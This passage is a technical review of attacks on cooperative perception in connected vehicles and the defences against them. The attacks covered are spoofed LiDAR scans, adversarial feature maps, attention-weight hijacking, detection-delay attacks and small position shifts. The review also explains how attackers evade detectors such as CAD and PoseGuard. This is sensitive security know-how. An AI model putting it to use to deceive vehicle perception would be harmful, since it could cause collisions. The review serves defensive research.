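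The standard V2X messages carry object lists, so these late-fusion results are the closest to what an attacker could do with standard equipment.

### Raw LiDAR points

Under early fusion, the attacker has to send a whole scan, and a crude fake is easy to recognise. If the scan contains points for a car but still shows all of the road behind it, something is wrong, because a solid car would have blocked the laser pulses that reached that part of the road.

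Zhang and colleagues therefore start from the attacker's real scan. They use *ray casting*, which means they place a computer model of a car at the chosen spot, calculate where the LiDAR's actual laser directions would hit its surface, and replace the original points along those directions. The fake car gets about as many points as the attacker's LiDAR could have measured on a real one, and the road behind it disappears from the scan. The attack worked in 86.0% of scenarios.

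Removal is harder because the attacker can't delete the points that the receiving vehicle and the honest senders measured. Deleting the target from the attacker's own scan worked in only 5.3% of scenarios. The full attack instead surrounds the target with false points, forming a surface whose shape Zhang and colleagues optimised in advance to confuse the detector. This attack succeeded in 87.3% of scenarios because the detector no longer recognises a car among the real points, which are still in the merged scan.

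In the false scans, some rays pass through the front of the fake object, which is physically unrealistic but puts more points on the sides that honest vehicles can see. CARLO, an earlier check that looks for such see-through objects in a single scan, flagged 77.7% of these attacks, with a false positive rate of 3.9%. When the attacker let no rays through, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Checking each scan separately is therefore not enough against a careful attacker, so Zhang and colleagues' detector, CAD, compares what several vehicles can see.

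### Feature maps: the first attack

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented the first attack on shared feature maps. The attacker's car computes a genuine map and then changes each number in it by up to a small fixed amount. The attacker has a copy of the neural network, so it can calculate whether raising or lowering each number will do more damage to the output. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

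The tests used LiDAR scans that a simulator generated from recordings of real drives. One vehicle was the attacker. The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

| Vehicles in total | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, learned fusion | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Attack, learned fusion | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Attack, simple averaging | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Honest senders dilute the attack. When the vehicles' maps are simply averaged, the attacker's map makes up half of the result with two vehicles and a sixth with six. Adding attackers has the opposite effect. With learned fusion, three attackers working together among six vehicles lowered average precision to 0.35.

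The attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the network. When Tu and colleagues calculated the changes on a substitute network they had trained, average precision with two vehicles fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, because the substitute's feature maps were unlike the victim's. After they trained the substitute to produce maps like those the attacker could intercept, average precision fell to 0.72.

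Keeping the network secret would therefore help, but every participant needs a copy. Wang and colleagues add that manufacturers may have to share networks to make their cars compatible, and that an attacker could extract one from a car's hardware or a software update.

Tu and colleagues also trained the fusion network on attacked examples. With four vehicles, one of them an attacker, this raised average precision from 0.52 to 0.90, the same as with no attack. However, the defender has to know what kind of attack to train against. With three attackers, the same network's average precision fell to 0.75.

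The attack is poorly suited to causing a crash because it produces errors all over the scene instead of where the attacker wants them. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced it, it added an average of 56 false bounding boxes per frame, including some that were off the road or facing the wrong way. It inserted an object at a chosen spot in only 21.7% of scenarios and removed one in 14.0%. It also requires every vehicle's data for the current frame, which would reach a real attacker too late.

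### Aiming at one object, one frame ahead

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes intermediate fusion as the hardest kind to attack, because the false feature map must still have its effect after both fusion and detection. Zhang and colleagues found a way to attack it for a chosen object by changing only the cells around that object, which is possible because a feature map keeps the layout of the scene.

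The attacker also prepares a starting point for the calculation by adding a dense cluster of fake points to its own scan and computing a feature map from the result. No other vehicle receives the scan, so the points don't have to look realistic. The attacker then uses the neural network to refine the numbers in the feature map. With one refinement per frame, insertion worked in 21.0% of scenarios without this starting point and 74.7% with it. The final version, which also works one frame ahead and keeps improving the same change from frame to frame, succeeded in 90.0%.

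Timing makes the attack harder. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second starts a new frame every 100 ms. To calculate the ideal change for frame 8, the attacker would need everyone's data for that frame, but by the time the data arrives, the receiving vehicle is already merging it.

So the attacker calculates the change from everyone's frame 7 data, shifts it by the distance the target should move by frame 8, and applies it to its own frame 8 data as soon as that is ready. It can then send the false message about as promptly as an honest one. Using older data makes little difference because objects don't move far in a tenth of a second. For insertion under early fusion, the success rate was 83.7% with current data and 86.0% with the previous frame.

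On a computer in a vehicle, ray casting took less than 60 ms and preparing a false feature map took 89 ms. For feature maps, the other vehicles' data also has to reach the attacker and the false map has to reach the victim. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the calculation to

$$
T - 2t
$$

where T is the 100 ms cycle and t is the transmission delay. If all 89 ms count towards this limit, t can be at most about 5 ms. That is tight for data as bulky as feature maps, though a faster processor would leave more room.

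### What counted as success

The 300 scenarios for each goal came from OPV2V, a public set of simulated drives. Each scenario had three to five connected vehicles, including one attacker and one victim, and a target less than 30 metres from the victim.

| Fusion | Insertion | Removal | Mean IoU of inserted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 86.0% | 87.3% | 0.55 |
| Intermediate | 90.0% | 99.3% | 0.46 |
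| Late | 98.7% | 0.3% | 0.96 |

An appendix gives 93.0% instead of 99.3% for removal under intermediate fusion, apparently with the same method. Either way, removal usually worked.

The criterion for insertion was lenient, because any overlap between a detected box and the target area counted as a success. A fake car 1.8 metres wide that appears 1.7 metres too far to one side still counts, because it overlaps the intended position by 10 centimetres, even though it may be mostly in the next lane. Removal had a strict criterion and counted only if no detected box overlapped the target.

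The mean IoU counts failed insertions as zero. Excluding them, the mean is about 0.64 for early fusion and 0.51 for intermediate fusion. So under intermediate fusion the typical fake was in roughly the right place, but many would have failed the 0.7 threshold that Tu and colleagues used. Rough placement may still be enough for an attacker who wants a car to brake.

Distance from the target affected attacks mainly under early fusion, where an attacker close to the target has more laser rays to work with and honest vehicles farther away contribute fewer genuine points. Attacks on feature maps showed no clear pattern with distance, since the attacker can change the cells around a distant target as easily as around a near one.

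Zhang and colleagues also tested an unreliable network by dropping 10% of the shared data at random. Success rates fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and about half of that drop came from the loss of the attacker's own messages. Every attack they tested this way still worked at least 60% of the time. Small errors in timing and position made hardly any difference.

Pedestrians were easier to remove than vehicles because the detector assigns them lower confidence even without an attack. Removal was hard with one fusion network, FPV-RCNN. Its second stage merges proposed boxes, much as late fusion does, so an honest vehicle's detection can still be kept at that stage.

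### Replays from Mcity

Zhang and colleagues recorded eight short traffic scenes at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle tests at the University of Michigan. Three Lincoln MKZs with LiDAR, GPS and V2X radios served as attacker, victim and honest neighbour. The researchers later added the attacks to the recordings and tested how Baidu's Apollo driving software responded to the false data.

In one scene, the victim was turning right on a green light while the attacker's car stood on another road, more than 30 metres away. Under early fusion, the attacker was too far away to fake an obstacle directly in front of the victim, so it inserted a moving car whose path would cross the turn. The fake car appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. Under intermediate fusion, the attacker could put an obstacle directly in front of the victim in 92% of frames.

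In another scenario, the victim was pulling out of a parking space as a car approached from behind. The early-fusion attack hid the approaching car for 45 frames, then failed for the last five because the car had moved too far from the attacker. By then it was too late to avoid a collision, which Apollo reported. The feature-map attack hid the car in 96% of frames.

Across the eight scenes, the early-fusion attacks worked in 87% of frames for insertion and 79% for removal. The feature-map attacks worked in 92% of frames for insertion and 95% for removal. In every scene, the attack caused the stop or collision that the attacker intended. The scenes were hand-picked and put the attacker in a useful position, so the results show that the attack can cause a crash but not how often an attacker would get the chance.

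### Taking over the fusion weights

Honest senders weakened the attack by Tu and colleagues because each of them contributed to the result. Many newer fusion networks weight senders unequally, using *attention*. For each cell of the map, the network scores how well each sender's numbers match the receiving vehicle's own and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. This is meant to give more weight to the sender with the most useful view.

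Wang and colleagues developed a removal attack called SOMBRA that exploits the weights the network gives to each participant's data. It changes the attacker's feature map so that the target object disappears and the attacker's weight increases. Since the weights add up to 1, this lowers the weight of everyone else's data, including the receiving vehicle's own.

If the scores start out bounded, the attacker's weight α can reach at most

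$$
\alpha \le \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1}
$$

where N is the number of vehicles and Δ is the amount by which the attacker raises its score. With five vehicles and no manipulation, this comes to 0.2, an equal share. Raising the score by 3 lifts the limit to 0.83. With 50 vehicles, the same increase allows only 0.29, but an increase of 6 allows 0.89. A modest further change can therefore cancel out the effect of 45 extra honest vehicles.

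The tests covered four fusion networks on OPV2V. The attacker received data only from the victim, as could happen when the other senders are out of the attacker's radio range. An attack on one object counted as successful if no box overlapped the object and the frame contained at most two false boxes. "Earlier method" means the approach of Tu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues under these conditions. Its results are much lower than the 99.3% above because the conditions are tighter.

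| Fusion network | Visible target: earlier method / SOMBRA | Hidden target: earlier method / SOMBRA | SOMBRA removes every object |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 15.3% / 99.6% | 45.4% / 98.8% | 99.95% |
| CoAlign | 1.1% / 99.1% | 2.9% / 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Where2comm | 2.6% / 78.2% | 8.0% / 77.8% | 55.2% |
| V2VAM | 99.8% / 97.4% | 93.7% / 97.2% | 100% |

"Visible" means visible to the victim's own LiDAR. These results are the most worrying because the victim's own sensor had measured the object, yet the fused result left it out. Wang and colleagues' headline figure of 99% doesn't hold for Where2comm, where the figure is 78%, which is still high. On V2VAM, the earlier method hid the target just as often but also removed nearly all the other objects.

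A simulated traffic jam with 50 connected vehicles gave similar results. SOMBRA removed every object when used against CoAlign and V2VAM. Where2comm missed 71% of objects under attack, compared with 25% without an attack. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 90% even when the attacker calculated the changes on a different network, much higher than Tu and colleagues achieved in 2021. Keeping the network secret may therefore protect less than those early results suggested.

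SOMBRA changes the whole feature map. According to *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), this makes it easier for the defence LUCIA to detect than attacks that change only the area around the target, because LUCIA compares whole maps.

### Errors in the blind spots

A receiving vehicle can check outside data against its own detections wherever it has a clear view, but an attacker can avoid this check by placing errors where the vehicle can't see. *GCP* (2025) describes one such attack, called *blind area confusion*, in which the attacker uses the feature map that the victim shares to work out which areas the victim can't see and concentrates false detections there. Cooperative perception is supposed to reveal new objects in those areas, so the victim can't easily tell a fake from a useful warning.

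Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Pretend Benign*, developed a related attack in which the attacker passes for an honest participant. On V2V4Real, a dataset recorded on real roads, it cut average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.3 from 0.68 to 0.24, compared with 0.50 for the attack by Tu and colleagues. Lin and colleagues also tested both attacks against ROBOSAC, a defence that looks for a group of senders whose combined result agrees with the victim's own detections. *Pretend Benign* got past it at least some of the time, which the older attack never did.

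Several attackers do more damage than one. In tests for *GLST* (2026), an undefended victim's average precision at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.37 with one *Pretend Benign* attacker to 0.09 with four.

*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) notes that blind area confusion does not target a particular object, and that other vehicles can expose it by comparing their views. At the junction, the roadside unit can see the hidden half of the crossing, so its data can expose a fake child there. If the waiting car is the only sender with a view of that half, no other data can contradict the fake child.

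### Delaying perception

An attacker can also keep the victim from getting detection results in time to act on them. Wang, Song and colleagues do this in *CP-FREEZER* by overloading the last step of object detection.

A detector first proposes many boxes, often several for the same car. It discards those with low confidence and then runs *non-maximum suppression*, which keeps the most confident box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the rest. This is normally quick because few boxes remain and most are soon deleted. But the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes. There are at most 946 pairs to compare for 44 boxes, and about 500,000 for 1,000.

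The false feature map therefore makes the detector propose as many boxes as possible, each with a confidence score just high enough to pass the first filter. The attack also keeps the boxes small and spread out, so they rarely overlap and can't be filtered out early.

The table gives average times for the whole perception process on two graphics processors. The researchers' test vehicle used the older one, an RTX 2080 Super. An attack counted as successful if processing took longer than 1.5 seconds.

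| Fusion network | Boxes, normal / attacked | RTX 2080 Super, normal / attacked | Success | RTX 4090, normal / attacked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 44 / 1,236 | 0.04 / 2.98 s | 99.6% | 0.02 / 1.29 s | 1.1% |
| CoAlign | 47 / 1,603 | 0.05 / 4.08 s | 100% | 0.02 / 1.73 s | 99.8% |
| V2VAM | 21 / 340 | 0.04 / 1.01 s | 15.3% | 0.02 / 0.48 s | 0% |
| Where2comm | 19 / 506 | 0.05 / 2.25 s | 96.9% | 0.03 / 1.04 s | 0.6% |

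The 100% success rate that Wang and colleagues highlight is for CoAlign on the older processor. Faster hardware helps, but even the shortest processing time under attack, 0.48 seconds, is almost five LiDAR cycles. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in that time, and about 41 metres in the 2.98 seconds that AttFusion took on the older processor.

Lowering the limit on how many boxes enter the final step reduced the delay, but processing still took up to 20 times longer than normal, and a low limit risks dropping real objects in busy traffic. Training on attacked examples, which had worked well for Tu and colleagues, reduced the average precision of most of the networks to zero.

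ROBOSAC made the delay worse because it runs perception repeatedly with different groups of senders, and each run that includes the attacker is slow. For AttFusion on the faster processor, it restored average precision from 0 to 0.71, but the average increase in processing time rose from 81 to 778 times the normal time.

All these timings come from public research code, and a production system might filter boxes much faster. It could also run a separate detector on the vehicle's own sensor data and use that result whenever the shared one is late. The attack would then make the vehicle lose its view of the hidden half of the crossing, much as jamming would, but the vehicle would still see the road ahead.

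## Comparing the space that vehicles report as free or occupied

Zhang and colleagues paired their insertion and removal attacks with a defence called CAD (Collaborative Anomaly Detection), in which every vehicle sends an occupancy map along with its usual perception data. The receiving vehicle compares and merges the maps, then checks its list of detected objects against the merged map. An attacker can falsify its own map but not the maps of honest vehicles. A fake car has an effect only if it appears in the receiving vehicle's object list, where the honest maps can contradict it.

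### Building and merging the maps

Each vehicle starts with its own LiDAR scan. It uses its stored map to delete points off the road, then fits a plane to the ground and deletes the points on that plane. The remaining points should belong to objects on the road. The vehicle clusters them and marks the convex hull of each cluster, seen from above, as occupied.

To find free areas, the vehicle divides its surroundings into 360 sectors of one degree each. Every laser in the LiDAR points down at a slightly different angle and traces a separate ring on the ground. The vehicle marks a patch as free where several neighbouring rings in a sector contain only ground points and no object point lies between them. The rest is unknown, including everything more than 50 metres away, where laser points are too sparse to be reliable.

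The vehicle also tracks each cluster from scan to scan to estimate its motion, and attaches the estimate to the occupied area. It sends the areas as polygons, at about 10 kilobytes per map. Ten maps a second come to 800 kbit/s, about seven times the rate of the largest object messages, so seven or eight vehicles would fill the basic European channel. CAD therefore suits a system that already has the bandwidth for feature maps.

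Two vehicles rarely scan at the same instant, so the receiving vehicle corrects for movement, as it does with object lists. It shifts each area reported as occupied to where that area should be at the time of the receiver's latest scan, and removes the new position from the area that the same sender reported as free.

Now it can compare. Let O<sub>i</sub> and F<sub>i</sub> be the occupied and free areas reported by vehicle i, with i = 0 for the receiving vehicle. The contested ground K is everything that one vehicle reports as occupied and another as free:

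$$
K = \bigcup_{i,j} \,(O_i \cap F_j)
$$

The receiving vehicle ignores contested patches smaller than a set area and raises an alert for larger ones. It then merges the maps, leaving out the contested ground:

$$
\begin{aligned}
O' &= O_0 \cup \Big(\bigcup_{i\ge 1} O_i - K - F_0\Big)\\
F' &= F_0 \cup \Big(\bigcup_{i\ge 1} F_i - K - O_0\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The receiving vehicle marks an area as unknown when other vehicles disagree about whether it is free or occupied. It leaves its own map unchanged unless a separate check has found that its sensors are compromised. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) describes an alternative that gives each grid cell a probability of being occupied. If one vehicle misses a car that the others detect, the probability drops in the cells where they detect it, and cells with intermediate probabilities count as uncertain.

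Finally, the receiving vehicle tests its detected boxes, Y, against the merged map:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{insert}} &= \bigcup_{y \in Y} (y \cap F')\\
E_{\text{remove}} &= \bigcup_{o \in O'} (o - Y)
\end{aligned}
$$

A bounding box in an area reported as free suggests an inserted object, while an occupied area without a box suggests a removed one. Each test has its own minimum area, below which CAD raises no alert.

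### A fake car and a missing car at the junction

Suppose the vehicles at the junction share feature maps, the roadside unit also has a LiDAR, and the attacker controls the waiting car. The attacker inserts a fake car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide on the hidden half of the crossing. That ground is unknown in the receiving vehicle's map and free in the roadside unit's map. If the attacker leaves it unknown in its own map, no two maps conflict, and the merged map has free ground there, 8.1 square metres of which the fake car covers. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a later paper that tested CAD, gives the minimum area for an alarm as about 2.7 square metres in its main text and 1.7 in an appendix. The fake car exceeds both, so CAD raises an alarm.

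The attacker could instead mark the spot as occupied. This contradicts the roadside unit's map, so the spot becomes unknown in the merged map and the car's bounding box no longer overlaps free ground. The conflict still raises an alert, but a weaker one. The receiving vehicle can detect that one map is wrong about the crossing, but it can't determine whether the car is real.

Now suppose a real car has stopped on the hidden half, and the attacker removes it from the fused result. The roadside unit's LiDAR hits two sides of the car, and their convex hull is a triangle with half the car's footprint, or about 4 square metres. No detected box covers this occupied area, so CAD again raises an alarm, though by a smaller margin.

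### What the detection rates count

Zhang and colleagues tested CAD on the 300 simulated scenarios per goal that they had used for the attacks. The attackers in these tests falsified their own maps to avoid conflicts. The results use several different denominators.

| Attack | Attack succeeded | CAD flagged the target | Errors flagged in the whole scan | False positive rate | Errors flagged with own map only |
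|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, insertion | 86.0% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.0% | 71.7% |
| Early fusion, removal | 87.3% | 81.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% | 24.0% |
| Intermediate fusion, insertion | 90.0% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% | 70.4% |
| Intermediate fusion, removal | 99.3% | 83.6% | 42.5% | 2.2% | 28.7% |
| Late fusion, insertion | 98.7% | 80.8% | 84.8% | 2.7% | 78.1% |

The rate for flagging the target is a share of all attack scenarios, including those in which the attack failed and left nothing to flag. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 91.5%, is not explained, but it is probably the share of successful attacks that CAD caught. Across the four attacks on early and intermediate fusion, CAD flagged an average of 83.0% of scenarios and the attacks succeeded in 90.65%, and 83.0 divided by 90.65 is 91.6%. If so, the attacker succeeded without an alarm in 2% of scenarios for insertion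 under early fusion and in 16% for removal under intermediate fusion.

The whole-scan rates include the detector's ordinary mistakes, such as a real car that it missed without any attack. Many of those missed cars are beyond the maps' 50-metre range, which is the main reason the rates are as low as 38% and 42.5%. These low rates don't mean that CAD overlooks most removal attacks.

The abstract's false positive rate of 3% fits every row except removal under early fusion. Most false alarms involved a box that was in roughly the right place but fitted the object badly. More than 80% of the false alarms were over 60 metres from any honest vehicle, where they are less likely to make a car brake. Matching the receiving vehicle's camera image to the shared LiDAR points, as an older system called LIFE does, also caught about 80% of early-fusion attacks, but with a false positive rate of about 26%.

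The last column covers an attacker who falsifies its map across the whole scene, so that most of the merged map becomes unknown. The receiving vehicle still has its own map, and Zhang and colleagues treat the rates in that column as a lower bound. But those rates are averages over the whole area around the vehicle. In the hidden half of the crossing, the receiving vehicle's own map is blank and offers no protection.

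In the recordings from Mcity, CAD flagged 85.3% of errors with a false positive rate of 2.6%. In the right-turn scene, where the fake car was in the victim's blind spot, the honest neighbour could see the empty road, and the alarm came when the fake was 15 metres from the victim. In the scene where a hidden car approached from behind, the warning came 2.1 seconds before the possible collision. Across all eight scenes, warnings came an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or braking. A car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes hard, so an automated car could still react in time if it acted on the alarm at once.

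The whole process took 92 ms on a computer in a vehicle, slightly less than one LiDAR cycle. Transmitting the map took about 10 ms of that and the consistency checks 15 ms.

CAD detected far fewer attacks when it did not correct for motion. When Zhang and colleagues delayed scans by 100 ms at random, CAD without the correction flagged only 35% of insertion errors and 15% of removal errors at a false positive rate below 5%. With the correction, it flagged 60% and 40%. Position errors of up to 0.2 metres lowered detection by only about three percentage points.

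### Ground that no honest vehicle can see

CAD can expose a false object only if at least one honest vehicle sees the object's reported location, so it doesn't help when the waiting car is the only source for the hidden half of the crossing. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) uses the term "verification asymmetry" for the receiver's inability to check the evidence that makes a sender useful.

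In the simulated scenarios, honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres. But every scenario included at least one honest neighbour, and so few cars in Europe are equipped today that the receiving vehicle will usually have none. The average is also a poor guide to coverage in the places that an attacker would choose. If the 95.6% refers to the full circle, the remaining 4.4% is 124 square metres, enough room for about fifteen cars.

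An attacker can look for such gaps, and CAD helps it by having every vehicle share its map. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* describes an attack, called MVIG, that does this. Its network learns from the last few maps how the vehicles' views overlap, predicts where they will be weakest two frames later, and places the fake there. The researchers ran it against CAD on the same set of scenarios:

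| Attack | Stopped by CAD |
|---|---|
| Insertion, method of Zhang and colleagues | 83.5% |
| Removal, method of Zhang and colleagues | 90.1% |
| Blind area confusion | 90.5% |
| Insertion, MVIG | 32.0% |
| Removal, MVIG | 78.2% |

The first two rows roughly confirm the original results. Blind area confusion puts fake objects where the victim can't see, so its result shows how much other vehicles' maps contribute. When the attacker accounts for what every vehicle can see, CAD misses two thirds of inserted objects. Removal is harder to optimise in this way because the attacker can't choose where the real object is.

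CAD still did better than the alternatives in the same tests. Three defences that compare detection results to choose which senders to exclude, including ROBOSAC, stopped only 12% to 21% of the ordinary targeted attacks.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* argues that attacks in blind spots do little harm because the blind spots are usually far away. In its example of the attack by Lin and colleagues, the nearest false object is more than 20 metres from the victim. Such distances may be typical of open roads, but at the junction the parked van hides ground only a few metres from the turning car.

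### How large an error the threshold lets through

Even on ground that everyone can see, CAD ignores small disagreements. The minimum area therefore determines how far an attacker can move a real car without an alarm. If a box of length L and width w shifts by a distance d, it covers new ground of area

$$
A = \begin{cases} L\,d & \text{for a sideways shift}\\ w\,d & \text{for a shift along its length}\end{cases}
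$$

With a threshold of 2.7 square metres, an attacker can shift a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide by 0.6 metres sideways or 1.5 metres lengthwise before A exceeds the threshold. With 1.7 square metres, the limits are about 0.4 and 0.9 metres. In practice, the attacker can often shift the car farther, because some of the newly covered ground lies in the car's own shadow and is unknown rather than free.

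Lowering the threshold would catch smaller shifts, but honest errors produce the same kind of disagreement. For example, a one-degree heading error can shift the reported position of a car 40 metres away sideways by 0.7 metres, creating a mismatch of about 3.2 square metres, which is above both thresholds. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) reports simulations in which satellite positioning errors alone created ghost vehicles, and the receiving vehicle counted on average one more object than there was. A threshold high enough to tolerate honest errors also lets a dishonest sender introduce errors of the same size.

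Pedestrians make the problem worse. A pedestrian box 0.6 metres square has an area of 0.36 square metres, so at either threshold CAD would ignore a pedestrian that the attacker had invented from nothing. The system needs a much lower threshold for small objects, and more false alarms follow. Zhang and colleagues measured this after adding pedestrians and cyclists to the simulation:

| Object and attack | Errors flagged | False positive rate |
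|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, insertion | 78.4% | 14.5% |
| Pedestrian, removal | 38.2% | 13.9% |
| Cyclist, insertion | 81.7% | 6.5% |
| Cyclist, removal | 29.4% | 6.2% |

The paper prints these pairs with the two labels swapped. This is apparently a mistake, since the paper then says that detection stayed stable while false positives rose by about 12 percentage points for pedestrians and 4 for cyclists. A false positive rate around 14% would be hard to tolerate at a busy crossing, where a vehicle most needs to know whether a reported pedestrian is real.

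Varying the tolerance by place can soften the trade-off. *GCP* gives a disagreement more weight where the receiving vehicle is confident in its own view and less where its view is poor. This keeps honest reports about the vehicle's blind spots from looking like attacks, but it also weakens protection there.

### Half-metre shifts that look like a lane change

PosePert, the attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, exploits this tolerance. It slightly shifts the detected position of a real car that the victim can see, over several consecutive frames. In the "move-in" version, a car in the next lane seems to drift into the victim's lane, and the victim brakes unnecessarily. In the "move-out" version, a car that partly blocks the lane seems clear of it, and the victim brakes too late.

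The attacker never has to move the reported position more than half a metre from the truth. The harm arises in the software that processes the detector's output. A tracker links detections from frame to frame to estimate each car's velocity, and a predictor then extrapolates its path. If the attacker shifts a car's detected position sideways by 0.25 metres in each of two frames, at a tenth of a second per frame, the car appears to be moving sideways at 2.5 metres per second. At that speed it would travel 5 metres in the next two seconds, well into the next lane. Real trackers smooth out some of this. In the tests, shifts of up to 0.5 metres per frame caused about 1.4 metres of accumulated tracking error, which the predictor amplified to an average error of roughly 3 to 5 metres.

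Shifting a box in an object list is easy, but shifting a car in a feature map is harder. Deleting the car and inserting it half a metre away fails because the old and new positions overlap, so the two changes interfere with each other. Instead, the attacker computes what the feature map would contain if the car stood at the new position and puts that into its own map. Honest vehicles still supply features for the true position, so the attacker amplifies its own features to outweigh them, but too much amplification distorts the box. A small neural network makes final corrections using only data the attacker already has. The whole calculation took 36 ms on a server.

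The researchers first tested the attack on single frames, using 300 simulated cases from OPV2V and 200 real cases from V2X-Real, which was recorded by real vehicles and roadside sensors. The shifts ranged from 0.5 to 2 metres. An attack counted as successful if the detected box had an IoU above 0.5 with the intended box. Attacks succeeded in 75% to 94% of the simulated cases, depending on the fusion network, and in 76% of the real ones.

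That criterion is somewhat generous. A 4.5-metre car that moves half a metre lengthwise has an IoU of 0.8 with its old position, which would count as a success even without an attack. An adapted version of the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues hardly moved the boxes in simulation but still scored 9% to 15%, so perhaps that should be subtracted as a baseline. PosePert's effect is far larger. It also had a success rate of 87.5% when the attacker and the victim used different detectors linked by a shared feature format.

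To see whether the shifts would matter for driving, the researchers then attacked three consecutive frames in 102 simulated and 45 real scenes, limiting shifts to 0.5 metres. They counted a scene as dangerous if the victim's software predicted that the other car would come within 3 metres.

| What the attacker knows of the victim's predictor | Dangerous, simulated | Dangerous, real recordings |
|---|---|---|
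| Its exact internals | 25–46% | 11% |
| Only its outputs | 19–28% | 7% |
| Nothing, so it practises on another one | 38–50% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 50% comes from the last row of the simulated scenes. On real recordings, the rate never exceeded 11%. Practising on a different predictor worked about as well as knowing the right one, so the attacker's lack of knowledge wasn't the obstacle.

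A victim vehicle can't react in recorded scenes, so the last test used a live simulation in CARLA, where the victim ran its own perception, tracking, prediction and speed control. The move-in attack made the victim brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. It lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. This deceleration of roughly 3 metres per second squared is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The move-out attack delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs, cutting the time to collision from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5. Two of the published examples ended in impacts at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h.

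With so few runs, the true rates are very uncertain, and 9 out of 12 is compatible with anything from about 43% to 95%. The speeds were also low, at little more than 20 km/h. Some attacks failed because the tracker absorbed the shift, and others because the victim's ordinary safety margins were wide enough that the false lane change didn't matter. A move-out attack also needs a vehicle that only just blocks the lane, because a half-metre shift won't make one in the middle appear to be out of the lane.

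CAD did badly against these shifts. With its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it caught 47% to 73% of the simulated single-frame attacks, most of which involved larger shifts. For shifts under half a metre, it caught 4.6%, no better than raising alarms at random. In the driving scenes, it caught 5% to 13%. On the real recordings, the occupancy maps disagreed so much even without an attack that CAD caught only 21.5% of the single-frame attacks, even counting those with large shifts.

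### Comparing feature maps one object at a time

Defences that compare whole feature maps did no better in the driving scenes. LUCIA and MADE both look for a sender whose map differs from the rest, and they caught 4% to 9% of attacks. A feature map in these tests had about 140,000 cells, and moving one car changes at most a few hundred of them. LUCIA gives each sender a trust score, and the attacker's score fell on average from 0.509 to 0.494 during an attack, too little to reduce the attacker's influence.

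PoseGuard, the defence that the same researchers propose, looks only at the cells around individual objects. It works in three stages:

1. It picks out the objects that matter for driving, for example by moving each box half a metre and checking whether the vehicle's plan would change.
2. It compares the fused detection of each such object with a detection from the vehicle's own sensors, and drops the object if the two agree.
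3. For the remaining objects, it cuts the surrounding patch out of every sender's feature map and measures how much the patches differ. A difference larger than in 95% of clean cases raises an alarm.

At a false positive rate of 5%, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of attacks in the simulated driving scenes and 49% to 53% in the real ones. It also raised an alarm in all 22 live simulation runs. The calculation takes less than 5 ms.

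These rates depend on the attacker amplifying its features, because PoseGuard mainly detects that amplification. The researchers also tested the simplest form of the attack on single frames, without amplification or the final corrections. The table compares this simple form with full PosePert.

| Fusion network and data | Attack success, simplest / full | Caught by CAD, simplest / full | Caught by PoseGuard, simplest / full |
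|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 42% / 75% | 14% / 50% | 9% / 96% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 68% / 94% | 22% / 47% | 15% / 99% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 62% / 93% | 19% / 73% | 10% / 98% |
| AttFusion, real | 58% / 76% | 12% / 22% | 9% / 81% |

An attacker who expects PoseGuard can leave out the amplification. On real data, this lowers the attack's success rate from 76% to 58% but also lowers the chance of being caught from 81% to 9%, which seems to favor the attacker. The researchers describe PoseGuard as a way to limit the attacker's options and don't claim that it solves the problem.

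The 5% false positive rate is also high for a check that runs continuously. If each frame is a separate case, an object that reaches the third stage would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. The first two stages should remove most objects before the third, but the single-frame tests used only the third stage, and the paper gives no false alarm rate for all three combined.

PoseGuard needs feature maps, so it can't run on the object lists in today's standard messages. Its second stage alone would still work on those lists, because the receiving vehicle can compare a reported car with its own detection whenever it has a clear view.

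## Choosing which senders to trust

If a sender transmits false data about one object, the receiving vehicle has reason to doubt everything else that sender transmits. CAD, from Zhang and colleagues, doesn't account for this because it compares areas and keeps every sender. Other defences assess the senders and exclude suspicious ones or give their data less weight. Most of these compare feature maps, so they can't run on today's standard object messages. MATE is an exception because it works on object lists.

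### Sampling groups until one agrees

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROBOSAC. Suppose a vehicle receives feature maps from five senders, one of them an attacker. The vehicle first runs its detector on its own map alone. Then it picks a few senders at random, fuses their maps with its own, and compares the resulting detections with its original ones. If they are similar enough, it accepts the fused result. If not, it tries another random group. After a fixed number of failures, it uses only its own detections.

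The number of tries depends on the share of attackers, η, and the group size, s. A random group contains no attacker with a probability of about (1 − η)^s, so the chance of at least one clean group in N tries is

$$
p = 1-\big[1-(1-\eta)^s\big]^N
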